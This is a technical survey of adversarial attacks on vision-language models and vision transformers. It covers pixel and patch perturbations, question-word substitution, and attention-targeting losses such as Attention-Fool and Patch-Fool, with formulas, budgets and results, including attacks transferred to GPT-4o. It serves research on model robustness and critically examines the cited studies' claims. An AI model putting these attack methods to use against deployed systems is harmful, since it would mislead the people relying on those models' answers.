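In an older experiment, reported in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people looked at original and altered handwritten digits and said which digit they saw. This tests whether people still give the same answer, not whether they notice the alteration. A person may see noise all over a photograph and still make out the dog in it. "No" is then still a wrong answer to "Is there a dog?", but the attack has been noticed.

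### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Many attack studies have no human viewers and report similarity scores instead. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}},\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\delta_i^2$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller average squared change. *CoGA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters the image and the question together. It treats images with a PSNR above 30 decibels as visually indistinguishable from the originals, and reports 34.16 for its VQA images at 8/255. But any attack with that budget will pass this test, because the PSNR would be 30.07 even if every pixel value moved by the full 8 steps. The threshold would pass all the 8/255 bird photographs, even though viewers usually recognised them as altered.

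The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark in small windows of two images, then averages the results. Identical images score 1. SSIM is sensitive to damage to edges and textures, which PSNR treats like any other error. An image with a conspicuous mark can still score close to 1 if most windows are untouched.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to a trained image-recognition network and measures how far apart its internal features are. A lower score means a closer match. LPIPS matches human judgement well on many ordinary distortions, such as blur. Adversarial noise is harder to judge because it is designed to make a network respond to something people barely see. LPIPS also averages over the image, so, like SSIM, it handles small marks poorly.

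### An X across the picture

The X-shaped Sparse Pixel Attack changes only the pixels along two thin crossing lines. In *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026), the X covers 1,532 pixels of a 384 by 384 image, or 1.04%. Each pixel value can change by up to 0.25, or about 64 steps, which is a much looser limit than in the attacks above.

The attacker first fixes the X, then optimises the colours inside it using a CLIP image encoder. The loss moves the image's embedding toward wrong descriptions and away from correct ones. It also penalises large changes and abrupt jumps along the lines, but has no attention term. Hu and colleagues then gave the altered images, without further adaptation, to six vision-language models and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

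| Model | How the question gets image information | Correct before attack | Correct after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Joint self-attention | 68.00% | 47.45% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Joint self-attention | 64.00% | 48.87% |
| OpenFlamingo | Cross-attention layers in the language model | 45.00% | 14.29% |
| BLIP-2 (3.4 billion parameters) | Cross-attention in the query module | 63.00% | 18.75% |
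| BLIP-2 (4.1 billion parameters) | Cross-attention in the query module | 54.00% | 19.78% |
| InstructBLIP | Cross-attention in the query module | 68.00% | 44.67% |

The drops are only approximate. Every score before the attack is a whole percentage and those after it are not, so the two columns probably rest on different numbers of questions. The models also differ in their image encoders and training, so the larger losses can't be attributed to cross-attention. The drops don't measure how often yes/no answers flipped, because the questions also covered things like colours and counts. The attack is much better at disrupting answers than at producing a chosen one, since in a separate test on 214 images, LLaVA-1.6 gave at least one of the planned wrong answers on only nine.

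A change to only a few pixels can still be visible. The average error that Hu and colleagues report implies that the values inside the X move by about 44 steps on average, and a line that strong would be easy to see across a plain sky. GPT-4o rated the original images 3.65 out of 4 for naturalness and the altered ones between 2.71 and 2.89. Hu and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible in the paper's title, but in the appendix they withdraw any claim of uniform imperceptibility and say that the human studies are incomplete.

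The similarity scores don't establish which change is harder to notice. The X has a PSNR of 34.17, almost the same as *CoGA*, whose noise covers the whole image at a typical strength of about 5 steps. The X has a higher SSIM (0.973 versus 0.912), but the two studies used different images.

Hu and colleagues also tested the same images with changes to 1,532 pixels, chosen for their large gradients, instead of the X. These pixels had a slightly better PSNR but worse SSIM and LPIPS, so which change is less visible depends on the measure. They steered CLIP to the target class 94.44% of the time, compared with 83.44% for the X. Other attacks also place their changes selectively, by concentrating their budget in attended regions.

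Packed together, 1,532 pixels would fill a square of about 39 by 39, roughly like an adversarial patch, which replaces a small region with a pattern of any colours. Everyone can see a patch, and the attacker relies on people mistaking it for a sticker or a logo. Attacks that use shadows or unusual lighting work in a similar way. In the same naturalness test, three attacks of that kind scored between 1.78 and 2.32, below the X.

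### Resizing and compression

Many applications resize or compress a photograph before the model receives it, and either operation can remove a perturbation. If resizing averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels, random noise that shifts each pixel 8 steps up or down shrinks to a typical size of 2 steps, because most of the shifts cancel. A change with the same sign across the whole block survives the averaging.

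JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, generally more roughly for the fine ones. Suppose an attacker alternately raises and lowers the pixels of a flat grey block by 4 brightness levels, like a chessboard. With the standard tables at quality 50, every pattern in the added noise rounds to zero and the block comes out plain grey. If the attacker raised the whole block by 4 levels instead, the change would survive.

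An attacker can account for resizing by including it in the gradient calculation. Zhang and colleagues did so for Qwen3-VL's own preprocessing, so that the gradient reached the pixels of the original file. They did not require their images to survive any further rescaling or compression, and they say their perturbation budgets don't allow for it. Their results at 2/255 and 4/255 therefore apply to an attacker who can give the model the exact file. A photograph sent through a messaging app first might need a larger perturbation, which would be easier to notice.

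Hu and colleagues randomly resized and padded the image during optimisation to make the noise transfer better. Noise that works at many sizes also depends less on exact pixel positions.

### Replacing words in the question

According to *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), text attacks are more noticeable than image attacks because a word can't be changed by a single small step, as a pixel can. Whether anyone notices a changed question also depends on who reads it. A user who typed "Is there a dog?" may well spot a different question on the screen, but a question that software generates may never have a human reader.

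Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, introduced a widely used way of choosing replacements. It relies on BERT, a language model that learned to fill in hidden words. Wu and colleagues adapted the method to questions about images:

1. They hide each word in turn and measure how the question's embedding shifts relative to the original question and to the altered image. The words that matter most go to the top of the list.
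2. BERT proposes several replacements for each word.
3. They try the replacements in order of importance, first with one changed word, then with two and so on, until they have ten candidate questions.
4. They keep the candidate with the highest score.

The score is

$$0.7\,D(q',x')-0.3\,D(q',q)$$

where $q$ is the original question, $q'$ the candidate, $x'$ the altered image and $D$ a measure of the distance between embeddings. The first term rewards a question that no longer matches the image, and the second penalises straying from the original wording.

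A cap on the number of changed words is the text version of a sparse limit on image changes. The cap is coarse for VQAv2 because its questions average about six words, so replacing one word changes about a sixth of a typical question.

On VQAv2, the original word-replacement method alone had an attack success rate of 60.26% on ALBEF and 21.04% on BLIP, two models with cross-attention. Changing only the image with PGD, at 8/255, gave 41.30% and 15.89%. The joint attack reached 66.86% and 44.10%. Wu and colleagues attribute the strength of the text attack to how heavily the answer depends on the question. A less favorable explanation is that some of the new questions have different correct answers.

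### When the new answer is correct

A photograph shows a dog on a lawn and no cat. Asked "Is there a dog on the lawn?", the model correctly answers "yes". The attacker then changes "dog" to "cat", a substitute BERT could easily generate because it fits the sentence just as well, and the model answers "no". A scorer that still treats "yes" as the correct answer records a successful attack, even though the model answered both questions correctly.

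For a flip to be an error, the correct answer has to stay the same. If $a(x,q)$ is the answer a careful person would give to question $q$ about image $x$, the replacement must satisfy

$$a(x,q')=a(x,q)$$

"Is there a canine on the lawn?" meets this condition, and a "no" to that question would be a real mistake.

In one example from *CoGA*, the attack changed the question "is there a flag in this picture" to "is there a man in this picture", and the model still answered "yes". Wu and colleagues list this as a failed attack and attribute the failure to too weak a perturbation. If the model had switched to "no", the attack would have counted as a success, even if there was no man in the picture.

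A high similarity score doesn't show that a changed question still has the same correct answer. For the VQA questions, Wu and colleagues report an average of 0.857 on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in context. But "dog" and "cat" occur in much the same contexts, so swapping them may barely lower the score. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) say in *Is BERT Really Robust?* that TextFooler, their earlier word-replacement attack, preserves meaning, grammar and the category that people assign to a text. They tested it on text classification and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A film review usually stays positive after a few of its words change, but changing one noun in a short yes/no question can change the correct answer. The only safe check is to have people answer the new question.

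### A limit on word vectors

Some attacks avoid having to choose words by changing the vectors that represent them. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, AAAI 2026) presents one that adds a learned vector, with an L2 limit of 0.5, to the prompt's embedding and combines this with a perturbation of the image.

For the image, the attack uses a wavelet transform, which splits a picture into coarse and fine patterns at different positions. The attacker keeps the patterns at chosen scales and converts them back into pixels, so that the noise resembles natural texture. Fang and colleagues say this makes the noise hard to see and robust to image processing. They report that their attack held up better than the other attacks they compared under JPEG compression and two other treatments. They don't mention testing with human viewers whether the noise is visible,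 and they give the limit on pixel changes as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another.

The loss includes the size of the product of the image and text perturbations' gradients, a term meant to make the two perturbations reinforce each other. Since the attacker minimises the loss, this term would push the product toward zero, which is the opposite of aligning the gradients.

The results measure how closely a model's reply resembles the target "I am sorry", so they are not flip rates for yes/no answers. On VQAv2, LLaVA's similarity score for general questions rose from 0.475 to 0.859. A test on generated images separated the two parts of the attack:

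| Attack on LLaVA | General questions | Image-specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.472 | 0.495 |
| Image only | 0.438 | 0.829 |
| Prompt embedding only | 0.543 | 0.816 |
| Both | 0.854 | 0.903 |

On general questions, perturbing the image had no effect without also changing the prompt's embedding. An ordinary user can't make that change, because they can type only words, and there may be no other word whose vector lies within 0.5 of the original. Fang and colleagues also report success rates of 38% to 50% on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, which take questions as text. Their algorithm has no step that turns the learned vector back into words, so it is unclear what question those models received.

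## Why the answer's gradient makes little use of attention

The gradient of the answer margin reaches the pixels through the values and the attention weights. When attention concentrates on a few patches, the gradient through the weights becomes very small, even if moving that attention elsewhere would flip the answer.

### The value route and the weight route

Suppose the word "dog" in the question attends to the patches of an image. Let $z_j$, $a_j$ and $v_j$ be the attention logit, attention weight and value of patch $j$. The layer's output for that word is $o=\sum_j a_jv_j$. By the product rule, a small change in the image changes the output by

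$$do=\underbrace{\sum_j a_j\,dv_j}_{\text{value route}}+\underbrace{\sum_j v_j\,da_j}_{\text{weight route}}$$

The derivative of the softmax is $da_j=a_j\big(dz_j-\sum_k a_k\,dz_k\big)$, which turns the weight route into

$$\sum_j a_j\,(v_j-o)\,dz_j$$

A patch's logit therefore has little effect if the patch has little weight or if its value is close to the layer's output. When one patch has nearly all the weight, its value almost equals the output and every other patch has almost no weight, so no single logit has much effect. This softmax saturation doesn't weaken the value route, because a patch with a weight near one passes on nearly all of any change in its value.

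In cross-attention, an altered image changes the attention logits directly through the keys. It changes the queries only if the question's tokens already carry image information from an earlier layer.

### An example with two patches

Suppose the word "dog" attends to only two patches, one showing the dog and one showing the background. Their logits are 4 and 0, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018. The dog patch contributes 2 to the answer margin and the background patch contributes −2, each multiplied by its weight. The margin is $0.982\times2-0.018\times2\approx1.93$, so the model answers "yes".

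The table shows what happens as the gap between the two logits shrinks while the values stay the same.

| Logit gap | Weight on the dog | Margin | Gradient with respect to the gap | Gradient with respect to the dog's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.93 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.52 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.269 | −0.92 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

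At a gap of 4, the gradient predicts that lowering the gap by 5 would reduce the margin to only 1.57. The margin actually falls to −0.92, which flips the answer to "no". The weight route has a small gradient only at the start. Once the gap has fallen to 1, its gradient is larger than that of the dog's value.

The two gradients have different units, so comparing them isn't enough to tell which route an attack takes. The route also depends on how far a pixel change moves the logits and the values. If a pixel change moved the logit gap 14 times as far as the dog's value, both routes would contribute equally.

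PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the small gradient through the attention weights would be enough if it were the only one. But it is added to the gradient through the values, and where the two have opposite signs, the larger one sets the sign of the total. Suppose that raising a pixel value lowers the margin by 0.01 through the weights but raises it by 0.05 through the values. The total is +0.04, so the attacker lowers the pixel value, which strengthens the attention on the dog.

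An attacker can avoid the weak gradient by adding a loss on the logits, such as the background patch's logit minus the dog patch's. The gradient of this loss with respect to the gap is −1 at every gap. A loss on the background patch's attention weight still has a weak gradient, about 0.018 in size at a gap of 4, because the weight comes after the softmax. Neither loss is enough on its own, since moving attention may not affect the answer. For example, if the background patch's value also added 2 to the margin, the margin would be 2 at any gap.

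### Patches with similar values

The gradient through the weights can also vanish when attention is spread over several patches that carry the same information. If an attacker lowers the logit of one such patch, the softmax shifts its weight to the others, and the output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair.

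A dog usually covers many patches. Suppose it covers two, each with a logit of 4 and a value of +2, alongside the same background patch. Lowering one dog patch's logit to −1 leaves the margin at 1.93, because its weight shifts to the other dog patch. Lowering both to −1 brings the margin to −0.30. Raising only the background patch's logit, from 0 to 5, has the same effect. An attacker may therefore find it easier to draw attention to one chosen patch than to drive it away from every patch that shows the dog.

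Edin and colleagues report that self-repair occurred on all the inputs and language models they tested. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found a related failure in the language model Pythia-12B. They used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if they replaced one part of the network's internal state with its value from another prompt. The estimates missed many queries and keys that had a large effect. Recomputing the softmax exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, corrected most of these misses. Both studies concern text-only models, and neither involves an attack.

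### The 1-to-20 ratio

The main measurement in image models comes from Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*. For a self-attention head with input tokens $X$, attention weights $A(X)$ and value matrix $W_V$, they write the gradient as

$$\big[(\nabla_X A(X))\,X+A(X)\,1_X\big]W_V$$

where $1_X$ is a matrix of ones. The first term is the weight route and the second is the value route. They divided the size of the first by the size of the second, entry by entry, and took the median over tokens and heads.

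Lovisotto and colleagues compared the gradient that passes through the attention weights with the gradient that passes through the values. They did this for the Vision Transformer (ViT), for DeiT, which has the same design but is trained differently, and for DETR, an object detector. The gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller. In the first eight layers of the ViT and DeiT models, the median ratio over 100 images ranged from 0.027 to 0.080. They conclude that an attack on the answer alone treats the attention weights as practically constant.

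The ratio is much higher in the last layers. In the twelfth layer it ranged from 0.104 in DeiT-B to 0.469 in ViT-S, where the weight route was almost half as strong as the value route. The first layer of DETR's encoder had a ratio of 0.208. The measure is limited because it compares changes in a layer's output whether or not they affect the final answer, and because a median is barely affected by the few heads where the weight route may be strong.

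In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran 20 steps of ordinary PGD on an image for DeiT-S and found that the attention maps hardly changed in any layer, which fits this account. But their budget was 0.003, less than a single step on the 0–255 scale, so one would expect small changes anyway. In the much older models that Xu and colleagues attacked, the maps did change, even though the attack used no attention loss.

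### What makes attention easy to redirect

A weak gradient matters to an attacker only if attention can move a long way. To find out when it can, Lovisotto and colleagues built an artificial attention layer with random input tokens and changed only one of them. They counted the attack as successful if at least 95% of the queries gave that token a weight of 0.99 or more. Three things reduced the change they needed:

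- larger entries in the matrices that produce queries and keys
- more entries in each query and key vector
- input tokens whose average lies further from zero

The first two allow many small changes in a token to add up to a large change in its logits. The third separates the queries from the keys. In the artificial layer, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, and the distance between the clusters grows with the average while their spread stays the same. All the queries lie in roughly the same direction from a distant key, so moving that key toward them raises its logit for every query at once. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving a key toward some queries would move it away from others.

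Trained models largely meet these conditions. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. For the product of the query and key matrices in the first layer, this value was 0.80 before training, 60.96 in a trained ViT-B and 175.28 in a trained DeiT-B. In the sixth layer of ViT-B it was only 4.83, so layers probably differ a great deal in how easily an attacker can redirect their attention.

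### The Attention-Fool losses

Attention-Fool is the name that Lovisotto and colleagues give to attacks with a loss on the attention logits. The attacker replaces a small square of the image with an adversarial patch, then tries to draw attention to the token for that square. If $B^{hl}_{ji}$ is the logit between query $j$ and key $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $i^*$ is the token under the adversarial patch, the loss for one head is

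$$\mathcal{L}^{hl}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}B^{hl}_{ji^*}$$

The attacker maximises this average over the $n$ queries. A variant uses only the query of the class token, an extra token that ViT and DeiT use to gather information for the final classification.

It is hard to know in advance which head will be the most vulnerable, so the attack covers all of them. It combines the heads of each layer, and then the layers, with a smooth maximum:

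$$\mathcal{L}^{l}=\log\sum_h e^{\mathcal{L}^{hl}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\log\sum_l e^{\mathcal{L}^{l}}$$

The smooth maximum gives more weight to heads where the attack is already working. In tests, averaging over heads and layers did about as well, although in theory a plain average can favour many small changes over a few decisive ones. Using only the highest head did far worse: ViT-B still got 45.5% of images correct, instead of 0.1%.

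The attack also rescales the queries and keys in each head to an average length of one, so that no head dominates because its logits are large. Without this rescaling, adding the loss made the attack almost useless. ViT-B still classified 81.7% of images correctly, compared with 13.5% when the attacker used the answer loss alone.

Concentrating the loss on one layer usually weakened the attack, and the best layer differed between models. A loss on layer 1 alone reduced ViT-B to 0.0%, but the same loss on layer 2 left it at 39.1%.

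### Results on ImageNet

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. They put a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top-left corner of each image and let the attack choose any colours for it. The patch covered 0.5% of the image, or 0.17% for the two models that take 384-by-384-pixel images. They ran 250 steps of PGD, both without momentum and with it. Momentum carries part of the earlier gradients into each step. The table gives the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly.

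| Model | No attack | PGD, answer loss | + all queries | + class token | PGD with momentum, answer loss | + all queries | + class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
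| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 40.6 |

The attention loss helped most on ViT-B-384, where it cut accuracy under the momentum attack from 13.2% to 1.9%. It made no real difference on ViT-T, where the answer loss had already reduced accuracy to almost nothing. On DeiT-B with momentum, the all-queries loss weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 16.8% to 19.3%.

Momentum often helped as much as the attention loss or more. On ViT-B, momentum alone lowered accuracy from 13.5% to 3.1%, while the class-token loss alone lowered it to 2.6%. On DeiT-B, momentum lowered accuracy by 19.2 points, compared with only 2.3 for the class-token loss. The weaker attack's apparent failure to exploit attention is therefore partly due to poor optimisation, which an attacker can fix without using attention.

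When the attacker wanted one particular class instead of any wrong answer, the benefit mostly disappeared. On ViT-B without momentum, adding the all-queries loss reduced the success rate from 30.0% to 20.0%. With momentum, the rate rose slightly, from 42.7% to 43.1%. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that a targeted attack needs a different balance between the losses, because the targeted answer loss can't fall below zero, while the untargeted one can grow without limit.

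For yes/no questions, the targeted and untargeted gradients differ only in length, but that length affects the balance between the answer loss and any attention loss the attacker adds. When the model gives "yes" a probability of 99%, the untargeted gradient is 99 times shorter than the targeted one, so the same attention loss has 99 times as much relative weight. An attacker can avoid this imbalance by directly minimizing the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits.

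### Results on an object detector

DETR passes an image through a convolutional network and then through a Transformer, which outputs a list of objects with their positions. Lovisotto and colleagues tried to make DETR report only background, which resembles making a model wrongly answer "no" to "Is there a dog?". Their attention loss covered only one key in the first layer of the Transformer's encoder.

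The experiment used 100 images from MSCOCO, with 1,000 PGD steps and patches that each covered less than 0.64% of the image. The score is mean average precision, which reflects how many objects a detector finds and how accurately it places them. It excludes objects that mostly overlapped the patch, so that it measures the effect on the rest of the image. The four versions of DETR use a smaller (R50) or larger (R101) convolutional network, and DC5 marks those with a finer grid of image tokens.

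| Patch and loss | R50 | DC5-R50 | R101 | DC5-R101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.00 | 54.25 | 54.41 | 56.74 |
| 64 × 64, answer loss | 34.91 | 17.67 | 31.76 | 34.71 |
| 64 × 64, both losses | 21.03 | 7.34 | 2.07 | 4.19 |
| 64 × 64, attention loss | 29.52 | 15.03 | 2.05 | 10.18 |
| 56 × 56, answer loss | 37.74 | 24.13 | 32.06 | 38.28 |
| 56 × 56, both losses | 28.19 | 14.68 | 3.30 | 6.82 |
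| 56 × 56, attention loss | 38.14 | 20.18 | 5.60 | 14.27 |
| 48 × 48, answer loss | 42.08 | 27.69 | 37.89 | 41.32 |
| 48 × 48, both losses | 34.88 | 18.94 | 9.80 | 17.05 |
| 48 × 48, attention loss | 42.19 | 32.60 | 12.85 | 17.55 |

Adding the attention loss strengthened the attack in all twelve comparisons. In nine of them, the attention loss alone produced a stronger attack than the answer loss alone, although it does not specify what the detector should output. The three exceptions all involve the R50 networks and the smaller patches.

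These gains came from the first encoder layer, where the weight route was about a fifth as strong as the value route. This ratio is much higher than in most ViT layers, where the attention loss helped less, so the ratio is a poor predictor of how much an attack gains from an attention loss. Lovisotto and colleagues chose the first encoder layer because they expected large outputs from the convolutional network to make that layer fragile.

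They also checked whether the damage came from the one token they targeted. On R101 with the largest patch, they replaced that token with its clean version, and the score rose from 2.07 to 48.85. For a patch made with the answer loss alone, the same replacement raised it only from 31.76 to 33.35. The attention loss concentrated the attack in a single token. But a token supplies a value as well as a key, so this test doesn't show how much of the damage came through the attention weights.

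### Patch-Fool's loss after the softmax

Fu and colleagues use a loss on the attention weights instead of the logits. Patch-Fool first picks the image patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, adding up the weights over all heads and queries. It then changes that patch without limit to maximise

$$J=J_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\sum_l\sum_{h,i}a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

where $a_p^{(l,h,i)}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to the chosen patch $p$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\alpha$ is 0.002. When the gradient of an attention term points against the gradient of the answer loss, the attack removes the opposing component before taking a step.

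On DeiT-B with one altered patch, attacking with the answer loss alone left 22.12% of 2,500 ImageNet images correctly classified. Adding the attention loss without correcting for opposing gradients made the attack much weaker, raising accuracy to 63.46%. With the correction, accuracy fell to 18.95%. Drawing attention to a patch and changing the answer are evidently different goals, and an attacker who pursues both can easily become worse at changing the answer. With four altered patches, the answer loss alone reduced accuracy to 0.04%, and adding the attention loss did not strengthen the attack.

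Lovisotto and colleagues argue that a loss on the attention weights suffers from the same small gradients as the answer loss. When they ran Patch-Fool's loss with PGD and momentum on a corner patch, ViT-B kept 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-B kept 52.9%. The answer loss alone reduced them to 3.1% and 16.8%. These results are consistent with their argument, but they also replaced Patch-Fool's optimiser and its choice of patch, so the loss may not be the only reason the attack was weaker.

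### Small changes to the whole image

All these patches are easy to see. When Fu and colleagues limited the change within one patch to 8/255, DeiT-S still classified 66.83% of images correctly, compared with 6.25% when they set no limit. An attack that must stay unnoticed usually makes small changes across the whole picture, and an attention loss might help that kind of attack more or less than it helps a patch attack.

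Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, provide some evidence for that case. They found that the gap between the two highest attention logits in a ViT-B model could reach the hundreds. In 32-bit floating point, $e^{-110}$ rounds to zero, so at a gap of 110 the lower logit gets a weight of exactly zero and no gradient passes through it.

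Jain and Dutta's remedy is to multiply the logits in each attention block by a scaling factor before computing the attack. With this change, 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10 to 58.01%, compared with 61.10% without it. Ordinary PGD didn't match this even with 1,000 steps. However, they also appear to have measured accuracy on the rescaled network, so part of the drop may come from changing the model.

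They also found that multiplying every attention logit by 0.0001 lowered accuracy on unaltered images only from 87.43% to 86.23%. A factor that small makes attention almost uniform, unless the original gaps between logits were in the tens of thousands. The network would then depend little on where it attends, and the gradient through the attention weights would be weak partly because those weights matter little.

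An attack can also exploit attention using only a loss on the model's answer. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked models that label every pixel of an image. They placed a visible patch in one corner and used a loss on the output labels to impose a false label map on the whole image. The overlap between the output and the false map was 5.86% for a model without attention, 29.25% for one whose attention covered only nearby regions and 74.57% for one with global attention. The models also differ in other ways, and the patch could have spread its influence through its value vectors as well as through the attention weights it attracted.

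### Evidence from vision-language models

Lovisotto and colleagues say that their losses extend easily to cross-attention, but they tested them only on self-attention. DETR's decoder has cross-attention, but they attacked its encoder. No one appears to have published a measurement of the ratio between the gradient through the attention weights and the gradient through the values in a vision-language model. This ratio could differ considerably from the one in self-attention, because a word that spreads its attention over hundreds of image tokens may not saturate the softmax.

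*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measurement. It took the attention map of Qwen3-VL-8B, a joint self-attention model, and changed one region of an image at a time with a single gradient step. Regions with more attention before the attack had a larger effect on the attack's loss. Both routes predict this, because each includes the patch's attention weight $a_j$ as a factor.

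Kwak and colleagues also found that their attacks could draw attention away from the most attended region, even though the loss had no attention term. If the other patches' logits stay the same, the softmax should distribute the lost attention among them in proportion to what they already had. The measured correlation was 0.409, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation. An ordinary loss can therefore shift attention in a vision-language model, but this doesn't establish that the shift changes the answer.

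Deliberately attacking the value vectors can also work well. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes these vectors in the last attention block of CLIP-type image encoders so that, for example, the values for a dog resemble the text "cat". It reports that attack success improved by 36% on average over earlier methods, on models including LLaVA and GPT-4o. Those methods mostly targeted the encoder's final patch features rather than its attention weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether attacking values works better than attacking attention weights.

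A test from research on language models could separate them. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) changed a model's internal state, then ran the later layers with their attention weights frozen at the original values. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have come through those weights. They found that changes optimised only to produce a given answer often worked mostly through the weights, so an answer loss can act through attention. But they edited internal states directly, with no limit on how much they could change an image's pixels.

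In the two-patch example, if the attack had changed only the attention, freezing the attention weights would return the margin from −0.92 to 1.93. If the attack had reduced the dog patch's value from 2 to 0, the margin would stay at −0.04 and the answer would still be "no". The same test on a vision-language model would need only the clean image, the attacked image and white-box access.

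## Attacks that use attention to choose which patches and words to change

A model's attention map gives a rough idea of which patches and words its answer depends on, and an attacker can concentrate the changes there. The attacker doesn't have to try to change the attention itself, so the loss doesn't need an attention term.

*Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which concerns models that control robots, describes two simple ways to place a perturbation. Let $G$ be the gradient at each pixel, $\tilde A$ the attention map enlarged to the size of the image, and $M$ a mask that is 1 on the $K$ most attended patches and 0 elsewhere. The attacker replaces $G$ with

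$$G\odot\tilde A\qquad\text{or}\qquad G\odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the attack uses only the gradient's sign, as PGD does, the first version changes nothing. Multiplying a gradient by a positive number leaves its sign the same, so every pixel moves as far as before. The mask does make a difference, because it sets the gradient to zero outside the chosen patches and those pixels stay as they were.

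The Joint Multimodal Transformer Feature Attack (JMTFA), which Guan and colleagues published in 2024, also chooses words to replace in the question. It targets four older models that pick their answers from a fixed list. ViLT and VisualBERT use joint self-attention, while LXMERT and VLE have cross-attention layers.

### Relevance scores

Attention weights alone are a poor guide, because a patch can receive a lot of attention and still count against the answer. JMTFA therefore uses relevance scores. They come from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, who wanted to explain models' answers, not attack them. For one attention layer, the calculation is

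$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big]$$

Here $A$ holds the attention weights and $\nabla A$ holds the derivative of the answer's score with respect to each weight. The plus sign sets negative products to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. Chefer and colleagues include the gradient because heads differ in importance, so a plain average would distort the result.

In the earlier example with two patches, the dog patch has a weight of 0.982 and raises the margin by 2 per unit of weight. The background patch has a weight of 0.018 and lowers the margin by 2 per unit. The products are 1.96 and −0.04, so the dog patch scores 1.96 and the background patch, whose product is negative, scores zero. Softmax saturation in that layer doesn't shrink these scores, because the derivative is taken with respect to the weight after the softmax. But the background patch scores zero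 even though an attacker could flip the answer by drawing attention to it.

A model has many layers, so the method accumulates the scores in a matrix $R$, with a row and a column for every token. Each entry estimates how much the column's token has contributed to the row's token. In a single-stream model, $R$ starts as the identity matrix $I$, since each token at first contains only itself, and each layer updates it:

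$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

After two layers, $R=I+\bar A_1+\bar A_2+\bar A_2\bar A_1$. The terms $\bar A_1$ and $\bar A_2$ cover information that moved between tokens in only one layer, which is possible because a Transformer layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The term $\bar A_2\bar A_1$ covers information that moved in both layers. The model bases its answer on a classification token, and that token's row of $R$ gives a score for every patch and word.

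Guan and colleagues write a simpler formula for single-stream models:

$$\hat A=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_h\big[(A_i\odot\nabla A_i)^+\big]_{\text{norm}}$$

where "norm" stands for a normalisation step. Taken literally, this keeps only the term $\bar A_2\bar A_1$. A patch that the classification token attended to directly, in one layer only, could then score close to zero even if the answer depended on it.

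Models with cross-attention need separate matrices for each pairing of text ($t$) and image ($i$). The matrix $R^{ti}$, which records what image tokens contributed to text tokens, starts at zero because the two modalities have not yet met. When text tokens attend to image tokens in a cross-attention layer, Chefer and colleagues update two matrices:

$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+(\bar R^{tt})^{T}\,\bar A\,\bar R^{ii},\qquad R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar A R^{it}$$

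The bars on $\bar R^{tt}$ and $\bar R^{ii}$ mark versions that give equal weight to a token's own content and the content it has absorbed from its neighbours. If the word "dog" attends to a patch showing the dog's ear, and that patch has already absorbed information from the patch beside it, the first rule gives the neighbouring patch part of the credit. The second rule handles image tokens that already carry information from other words. In LXMERT, the classification token is the first text token, so the first row of $R^{ti}$ gives the score of each detected object.

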